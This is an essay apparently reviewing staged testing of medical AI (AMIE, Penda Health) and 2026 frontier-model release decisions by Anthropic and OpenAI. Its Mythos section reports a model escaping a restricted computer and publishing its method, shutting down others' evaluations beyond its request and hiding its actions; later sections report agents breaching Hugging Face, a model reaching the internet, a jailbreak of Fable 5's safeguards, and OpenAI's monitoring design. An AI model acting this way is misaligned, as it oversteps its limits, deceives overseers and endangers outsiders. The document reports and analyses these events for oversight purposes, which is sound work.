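| Trials in which clinicians see the system's advice | 3,368 | 39% |
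| Use built into routine work, or partly autonomous | About 100 | 1% |

The last row is the remainder if each study is counted only once. The third row includes both small pilots and large randomised trials, so it does not show how many systems have been rigorously tested. Across all stages, about 2,600 studies (30.5%) were randomised. The median study had 193 participants, and 35% had fewer than 100. The table also covers different studies at a single point in time, so it can't show what proportion of systems move from one stage to the next.

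Rokach also rated studies on a separate scale of autonomy and found 184 in which the system could adjust treatment without a clinician approving each change. In 125 of these, the system controlled blood glucose in diabetes, where a sensor continuously shows whether the treatment is working.

These counts are rough. Language models did most of the sorting, and they put 1,994 studies in ear, nose and throat medicine, far more than in cancer. Rokach attributes this to the many AI systems that read endoscopy images, but a sorting error seems at least as likely. The register also omits many tools that hospitals introduce as quality improvement, because quality improvement often needs no registration.

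### AMIE's consultations with actors

A conversational system is hard to test in a silent trial. AMIE chooses each question based on the patient's last answer, so there is no interview to study if the patient never sees its questions. Google instead tested AMIE with actors playing patients.

Medical schools use the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, in which trained actors play patients and examiners score the consultation. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version run by text chat. Actors played 149 cases, consulting AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians in random order without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist physicians rated AMIE better on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 24 of 26.

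The test favoured AMIE because doctors rarely hold a whole consultation by typing. Actors are also easier to interview than patients because they know their script. A real patient may book an appointment about one problem and then want to discuss another, as two people later did in Boston.

Google has since extended AMIE in several ways, testing each extension with actors. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors uploaded skin photographs, laboratory results and heart tracings during the chat. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE handled 100 cases over several visits, and specialists judged its reasoning non-inferior to that of 21 physicians, meaning it was not worse by more than a chosen margin.

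The most recent version of AMIE holds consultations by live video. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a pilot of 20 cases followed by a main study of 100, which compared AMIE by text, AMIE by video and physicians by video. AMIE had by then talked to real patients by text, but Google still went back to actors to test video. An AI company that followed the same practice would repeat its early tests when a chatbot gained a major new ability.

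### A physician's approval before any advice

In most countries only licensed professionals may give someone an individual diagnosis or treatment plan. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues therefore tested a restricted version of AMIE on 60 acted cases (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). It took the patient's history but gave no individual advice, and a second AI agent checked every reply and removed any such advice. AMIE then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. An experienced physician could edit both, and then either approved the message or asked to speak to the patient.

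The researchers gave the same restricted job to a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Evaluators preferred AMIE's histories, notes and proposed plans to those of both groups. But few clinicians have practised interviewing patients without advising them, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

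A physician's approval is a safeguard only if the physician notices the system's mistakes. In one case the researchers present, AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. Such an omission is easy to miss in an otherwise clear and complete note.

### The first patients in Boston

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before seeing a clinician. The hospital's review board had approved the study, the researchers had registered it in advance, and every patient gave written consent. Unlike the restricted version, this version of AMIE suggested possible diagnoses for patients to discuss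 at their appointments.

One of seven specially trained physicians watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to interrupt if someone seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or others, the conversation caused the patient significant distress, the supervisor saw potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

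After the first ten patients, the study paused recruitment as planned. Hospital staff working on the study read every transcript, checked that the supervision worked, and made no changes. The pause was a sensible precaution, but ten patients are only enough to reveal common faults. A problem that affected one conversation in ten would have had a 35% chance of not appearing.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation. The preprint mentions three occasions when a supervisor added or corrected something, including one where AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the version in The Lancet reports one hallucination and clinical clarifications in five cases.

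Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The highest rate reasonably compatible with this result is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

which is about 3%. In a service that held a million conversations a year, that would be 30,000 in need of a stop. The result also combines two versions of AMIE. After 50 conversations Google's research servers had become too slow, so the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but for each version alone the upper limit is nearly 6%.

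The patients were also at lower risk than average. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, so it could not test whether AMIE would recognise a real patient who needed an ambulance.

For the 98 patients who also attended their appointments, three doctors reviewed the records eight weeks later to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it first in 56% of cases, among its first three suggestions in 75% and among its first seven in 90%. No diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, so the standard of comparison was uncertain.

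Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the full medical record, and many also had AMIE's summary.

Clinicians confirmed reading that summary before 44 of the visits and found it helpful for 33 of them. One clinician rated it somewhat harmful because, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*, AMIE had listed lymphoma, a cancer, among the possibilities and the clinician feared this had made the patient anxious. The live supervisor had let that conversation continue.

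The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the next step, a randomised trial across the United States with the healthcare provider Included Health that will compare AI with standard practice. Google has since said that the trial is under way.

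Google Research's *SymptomAI* reports a randomised study in which 13,917 consenting people described their symptoms to one of five experimental AI agents. But this design is better suited to choosing between agents than to deciding whether people should use one at all.

### A faster route at Penda Health

Some medical AI reaches ordinary patients much sooner. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, and the clinician decides whether to change anything. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, compares 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some with clinicians who had the tool and others with clinicians who did not.

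In a sample of visits reviewed by independent physicians, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda (about one in 18) and treatment errors in 29,000. They found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

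Penda's study covered about 400 times as many visits as AMIE's. Penda's faster pace is easier to defend because AI Consult advises only clinicians, so its bad advice can hurt a patient only if a trained person accepts it. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses directly to patients, who might not be able to judge them. Penda also treated the work as quality improvement instead of an experimental treatment. The drawback of moving so fast is that the evidence on health remained weak even as the evidence on errors became strong.

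### Stopping rules, monitoring boards and equipoise

AMIE's four criteria determined when to stop a single conversation, but a trial also needs a rule for when to stop altogether. Suppose researchers would accept safety stops in 2% of conversations and decide to halt the trial if there are three or more in the first 20. If the true rate is 2%, they will halt by mistake less than 1% of the time. If the true rate is 20%, they will halt about 79% of the time. These numbers are debatable, but researchers have to settle them before seeing any results, so that the results don't influence the choice.

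AI developers' capability thresholds partly serve this purpose, but they rarely cover a release's effects on people. OpenAI set no such threshold for misuse of GPT-2 or for emotional harm from the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

An independent data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result, often oversees the stopping rule in large clinical trials. The board sees the results for each group during the trial, which the researchers usually do not, and can recommend changing or stopping it. The company normally makes the final decision, but would have difficulty explaining to a regulator why it had ignored its own board. In Boston, members of the study team reviewed the pilot. That may be enough for ten closely watched patients, but it is a poor model for a product launch, where the reviewers are often executives of the company that wants to launch.

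Equipoise is real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better. It makes random assignment fair, since researchers don't knowingly give any participant worse care. There is a good case that equipoise exists for AMIE. The system did better than physicians in most of the tests with actors, but physicians wrote more practical plans in the clinic, and nobody yet knows which approach leaves patients healthier. If AMIE proved clearly better halfway through the national trial, the researchers would have to consider offering it to everyone.

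Frontier developers have more trouble with equipoise. A company about to release a model usually believes that the model is an improvement, so it may see little reason to withhold it from a comparison group. Critics who consider the model dangerous may object to giving it to anyone. A trial can still be ethical if neither side has good evidence, because equipoise depends on what experts collectively know, even though individual researchers may have strong opinions. But randomisation protects only the people in the trial, not those outside it whom a user harms with the model's help.

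### Licensing frontier models as drugs

Some people have proposed going further and licensing frontier models the way governments license drugs. In the United States, a company must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days before first giving a new drug to people, and the agency can halt the study. Trials usually begin with a few dozen people and grow to hundreds or thousands. To sell the drug, the company must show that it is safe and effective for a stated use.

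The main attraction of this system is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody knows how much a new model would help a novice make a weapon, the model stays off the market until the developer finds out. Developers would also have a strong reason to pay for good trials, which they can now skip. Because every company under the same law would face the same requirement, a careful developer would not fall behind those competitors by waiting. This addresses the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its unconditional pledge to pause. Staged exposure would also limit harm, since a fault that appears among 100 people does far less damage than one that appears among 500 million.

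One objection is that a frontier model has no single use. The FDA can ask whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but no comparable question covers a system that writes software, summarises contracts and comforts lonely people. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the difficulty of defining the product as one of several reasons why simply copying drug regulation would work badly for frontier AI.

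A reasonable reply is to split the licence. A regulator could check the general model only for a few severe dangers, and require proof of benefit only from products with a specific purpose, such as diagnosis. AMIE illustrates both the case for this approach and its main weakness. For the Boston study, Google built it on Gemini models with no extra medical training. While Brodeur and colleagues recruited patients one at a time and had a doctor watch each of them, Google's cloud customers could use the same models. Almost a quarter of the patients had already used a chatbot for their own health. If only products that claim to be medical must prove their benefit, people may take their symptoms to other chatbots instead.

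Frontier models also change much faster than drugs, so the version that passed a trial may be obsolete by the time it is licensed. For medical software, the FDA partly addresses this by approving a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the product, so the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works well for retraining a tumour detector on more scans, but much less well for a new model with abilities that nobody planned, which is the case that worries people most. The regulator would need to say how large a gain in ability requires a new trial, and developers would have an incentive to understate their gains.

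Harm to outsiders is a more fundamental difference. A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, who can read the warnings and refuse. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the victims will not have agreed to the risk. This strengthens the argument for requiring permission, because users and developers can't consent on behalf of everyone else. But it weakens the argument for using clinical trials to decide, since a model could pass a flawless trial with thousands of users and still be dangerous in the hands of one person. For these dangers, a regulator would have to rely on uplift trials and tests that attack the safeguards, and the uplift trials so far have been small or inconclusive.

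Late approval can hurt people too. The researchers' estimate implies that if a regulator had kept AI Consult out of Penda's clinics for a year, patients would have had 22,000 more visits with a diagnostic error. Nobody would have known which patients were affected, whereas victims of a bad product can often identify themselves and complain. A regulator therefore has more reason to fear approving something harmful than delaying something useful.

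The harm from delay is less certain than the figure suggests, because fewer errors may not mean healthier patients, and Penda's own study did not establish that they do. A regulator can also allow limited use while evidence is gathered, as drug agencies do for some seriously ill patients who have no good alternative. Neither point eliminates the harm, which would be much larger for a general model with millions of uses. That is a strong reason for any licence for general models to require evidence only about a few severe dangers. A developer could gather that evidence in months, whereas proving that such a model is beneficial in all its uses would probably take longer than the model stays current.

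## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the delays that followed in 2026

Cyberattack is one of the few severe dangers that such a licence would cover. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of that danger, although no law required it to. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Two months later it released a related model with added safeguards to everyone, and the US government forced that model offline within three days.

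| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin wide use of an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and restricts it to selected partners |
| Early June | Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
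| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### A one-day review before staff could use the model

During training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and worried that it might damage the company's systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a new 24-hour precaution in which only a small group could test the model, and nobody could use it in tools that let it act on its own, such as those for writing and running code. Specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests, which included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no sign that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and research leaders lifted the restrictions.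 Staff began using it on 24 February, the day Anthropic's new policy replaced its unconditional pledge to pause.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a restricted computer and send the researcher a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation and it shut down similar evaluations that other staff were running. In a few cases it tried to hide what it had done.

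Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a day. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. Even if the rate were one in 10,000, testers who examined 5,000 independent outputs would have only a 39% chance of seeing at least one attempt. They would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance. The long working sessions in which the trouble occurred were also hard to imitate in automated tests.

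Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and says it has not seen the final version misbehave as severely. It plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with more realistic tests. But internal deployment was in effect a trial, because employees doing their ordinary work were the first to encounter the model's recklessness.

### Why Anthropic withheld it

Without human help, Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. In a test run by outside testers, it was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before criminals do, but a general release would have given those skills to both groups at once.

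In testing, the model failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks had weak security and no active defenders, so the evidence was strongest for attacks on small, poorly protected organisations, though the testers expected the model to do better with more computing time.

Human trials had little to do with the decision. Anthropic ran uplift trials in biology, including one in which people with biology doctorates planned catastrophic scenarios. Every plan had at least one critical shortcoming. Because such trials take time, Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model and used automated scores to check that the later version had similar abilities. It concluded that the risk from new kinds of biological weapon would have stayed low even after a general release.

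Anthropic stated explicitly that its decision to withhold the model did not come from its safety framework. That is creditable, but it means the framework would have allowed the company to release a model it considered too dangerous for general use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted-access programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities before the announcement. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. These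 were in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Meanwhile, Anthropic worked on safeguards that would let it offer a similar model to everyone. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers on this work by moving staff from other teams. It then launched one new model in two configurations. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to selected partners. Fable 5 had classifiers that blocked requests for potentially harmful help with cybersecurity and biology.

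Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It expected this to annoy users but preferred that to holding back the model's other abilities. The two months seem to have mattered more for building these safeguards than for settling how dangerous the model was, since Anthropic had no doubt in April that the model could help attackers and still thought so in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version.

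### Whether waiting cost Anthropic its lead

In October, Amodei cited the delay to defend Anthropic's safety record. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's claim that the company held Mythos back for four months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, quotes him as saying that holding it back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

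The delay before Fable 5's release on 9 June is more fairly measured from 7 April than from 24 February. The February model was an early version that Anthropic was still training, so it would have needed some of the 15 weeks between 24 February and 9 June before any release. By 7 April, Anthropic had published a full assessment of the final version, and Fable 5 came out nine weeks after that date.

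Anthropic mainly gave up the chance to sell the model widely during those weeks. Its own staff could use Mythos Preview throughout, so the company kept whatever research advantage the model gave it. It also seems to have kept its lead, at least in cybersecurity. In June an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had passed Mythos's level.

Even so, the nine-week delay was commercially costly, because new models appear every few months and customers who choose a rival may not come back. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that the decisions Amodei listed, including this one, were costly, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them. Amodei's claim is broadly plausible, but it overstates the length of the voluntary delay, and only Anthropic knows how many months ahead it was.

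### The government takes Fable 5 offline

Two days after Fable 5 became public, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, warned the administration about the model. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon showed officials a report on how its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. The demand to take Fable 5 down came from the administration.

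Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order under export control law that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

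The evidence behind the order looks weak. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

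Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but an outside expert largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

The administration based its case partly on Anthropic's reaction. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he had refused. Another person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access. Semafor, cited by Nolan, reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group of using the technique, but it could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the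 company.

Even so, the officials faced a hard decision. If the technique had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, each day of access could have helped attackers, and they could not immediately tell whether Anthropic's reassurances were right. A short suspension would have been easier to defend if they had told Anthropic exactly what worried them and asked independent testers to compare Fable 5 with other models over the weekend. That comparison, which did not need 18 days, was the most useful evidence in the dispute.

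### What allowed the model's return

Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI found no serious weakness in the version that the government had taken offline.

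The government also wanted commitments about the future. German broadcaster DW describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the restrictions had ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is a much vaguer condition than fixing a fault. Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with computing power for government research.

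Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria:

- how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could discover it

The Amazon technique would probably score high on the last of these, since it amounted to an ordinary request, but it would score close to zero on the first if Anthropic's comparison is right. Such a scale would have given both sides a specific question to test before the order, though it would not settle every dispute.

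### OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to the public, the government asked the company to stagger the release. At first, each customer needed individual approval. The public release followed on 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 became available again.

A delay before release is less disruptive than a recall because nobody has yet built a product or a hospital's software around the model. But approving customers individually is slow. If each check took one hour, checking 1,000 customers would take one official 25 working weeks. These checks also mainly test whether the customers are trustworthy, so the model's safeguards could still fail once less carefully chosen people use it.

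The request was not an order, but by 9 July OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that refused. After the Fable suspension, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the government first.

### What a limited release can test

Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of nine weeks before Fable 5, and a longer one over anyone who wanted the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. This matters because a flaw stays dangerous until programmers have written a fix and checked that it does not break anything, and users have installed it. The number of discovered flaws that users had patched by June would be a better measure of success than the thousands found.

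Limited release also shows how people work with a model over weeks, which a one-day review cannot. Widespread use by Anthropic's staff produced dozens of significant incidents, while a small pilot with the first outside partners produced no reports of serious misbehaviour. The staff used the model far more and under automated monitoring, so the lack of reports from the pilot is little evidence of safety, and a developer that had relied on its partners' reports would have missed most of the problem.

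Selected organisations also don't represent the public well. Glasswing partners had agreed to use the model for defence, and most had large security teams and reputations to protect. They had little reason to trick the model into helping with an attack, because it could already demonstrate attacks for legitimate work. The main protection in the public version, Fable 5, was a set of classifiers that would have made the model much less useful to these partners. The limited release could therefore test the model's abilities, but not the classifiers.

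Anthropic tested that protection separately. Before launch, testers including the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private companies spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Within two days of release, Amazon found a narrow jailbreak, which Anthropic assessed as minor. Releasing Fable more gradually, perhaps to 1% of ordinary subscribers for two weeks, would have exposed the classifiers to realistic attempts while fewer people could exploit a failure.

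The release also had no comparison group. Anthropic could have given Mythos Preview to half of a set of similar software projects and the previous model to the rest, then counted how many serious flaws each group repaired. Anthropic had to choose among applicants anyway, even if denying half the projects the better tool might have seemed irresponsible. Assigning some of the places at random would have shown how much the head start helped.

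Outsiders have to take most of the findings on trust. Anthropic chose the partners and promised to share what it learned, but it decides what to publish. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. The partners could confirm the flaws in their own products, and government testers examined the model independently. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the incidents among its staff, which were the most informative part of the trial.

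### Scarcity as marketing or control

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is a good way to advertise its power. Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the April announcement. He writes that two months later the company "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who would pay. People had similarly suspected OpenAI of advertising GPT-2 this way seven years earlier.

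The best evidence that the restricted release was not simply a publicity stunt is that Anthropic never put the less restricted version on general sale. In November, it was still offering that version's successor, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted security teams and life scientists. Outside tests also supported the claim about the model's abilities. Fable 5's safeguards made what Anthropic sold in June meaningfully different from what it withheld in April, and they blocked enough legitimate work that customers complained.

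Marcus's criticism still has some force, because a sincere precaution can also be profitable. Restricted access gave Anthropic close relationships with some of the world's largest companies, and those companies got better protection than a small hospital or a volunteer software project outside the programme. A developer can deal with this unequal protection by reserving places for the organisations that need help most and publishing how it chooses participants.

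The suspicion of political control is directed more at the government than at Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had cited autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as its reasons for refusing. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the export controls were an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models.

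Sacks denied any connection with the military dispute. The administration could also point out that it lifted the controls after 18 days, while Anthropic was still contesting the supply-chain label in court. But someone familiar with the episode told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", in which companies would avoid offending the White House. That fear is reasonable whatever the officials' motives were, because companies cannot tell a safety decision from a political one when the government has not published the test a model must pass.

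### Who can compel a delay

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so it can mainly intervene after release, and only in the European market.

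The US government has shown that it can stop a release, but only indirectly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The order shut Fable 5 down completely only because Anthropic had no reliable way to do this. A company that did might have kept the model running for American citizens. Export controls are therefore an awkward way to address a danger that an American user could cause just as easily.

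An executive order of 2 June gave federal agencies a larger role in AI security. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei welcomed the order as an incremental step but asked for binding law. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which American regulators can ground if they are unsafe. Under his plan, a qualified third party would test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. In November he also proposed controls on training and internal use.

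Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. Penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic acknowledges that this goes beyond existing law.

Anthropic's objection to losing Fable 5 is consistent with this plan, because the company complained about the lack of a transparent process based on technical facts. But a statutory process would also have to work quickly. Safeguards against political abuse would themselves cause harm if they made officials wait weeks for a third-party report while a dangerous jailbreak spread. A sensible law would let the government suspend a model for a few days on limited evidence, then require it to publish its reasons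 and prove its case before extending the suspension.

State laws mostly rely on disclosure. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. The New York law does not take effect until January 2027. Such laws make it risky for a company to conceal a danger, but they do much less to stop a company that discloses the danger and releases the model anyway.

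Congress could also weaken the states' powers. In June Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless the federal replacement was at least as strong as its own proposal. Zvi later criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill, arguing that it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Critics also objected that the draft seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

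### How often regulation has caused delays

Developers often warn that regulation will keep new models out of a country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tests this with 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom, relative to the United States. Based on public sources, the paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation.

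Regulation was therefore the main cause of about four in five delays, but delays were uncommon. The percentages suggest that the 68 cases count each market separately. If so, regulation was the main reason a release was late or withheld in about 7.5% of 750 possible cases. Meta accounted for a disproportionate share, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the European Union. Models that ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities never reached the UK late. The web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, reached the European Union 71 days late, although developers there could build on the model immediately.

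Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection, especially the use of personal data in training. The dataset contains no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed a release, but it ends before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The dataset also offers little guidance on what a safety regulator would do, because a company can fix a privacy problem without learning whether its model helps people attack computer networks.

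In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from either market or delayed its release there. Several models, including Mythos Preview, went only to selected organisations. The researchers now suspect that American national security policy may restrict Europe's access to frontier AI more than European regulation does. After June, European politicians had reason to agree, because users in the European Union and the UK had lost Fable 5 overnight through a decision made in Washington without the involvement of their governments or the Commission.

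## OpenAI's pauses over GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled one release, all without a government order. After the first pause it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its highest level of cybersecurity danger. The second pause began when another model reached the internet during training. The cancelled release was GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions.

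| | August pause and Astra | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A security incident in July, then signs of Critical cyber ability | A research model reached the internet | Worse alignment results than GPT-6 Astra |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | The October release |
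| What continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tests in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's defences | Plans to train the same base model further |
| Condition for going ahead | Stronger security and more evidence of alignment | Further safeguards | None announced for this version |
| Length | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | Never released; a successor followed after 50 days |

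### The August pause

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

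OpenAI also slowed down because of Astra. On 7 August, it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

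Before it started the large run, OpenAI wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and that its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as intended. It gathered this evidence from smaller runs, but did not announce a score that would let the large run go ahead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

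eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause "narrower than the word implies", and OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not halted all research. According to eWeek, Altman told TIME that the decision was not about a single incident. OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than the company expected. If so, two weeks spent mainly on security could have dealt with only part of the problem.

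Other companies had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. Two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

OpenAI's new monitoring system uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

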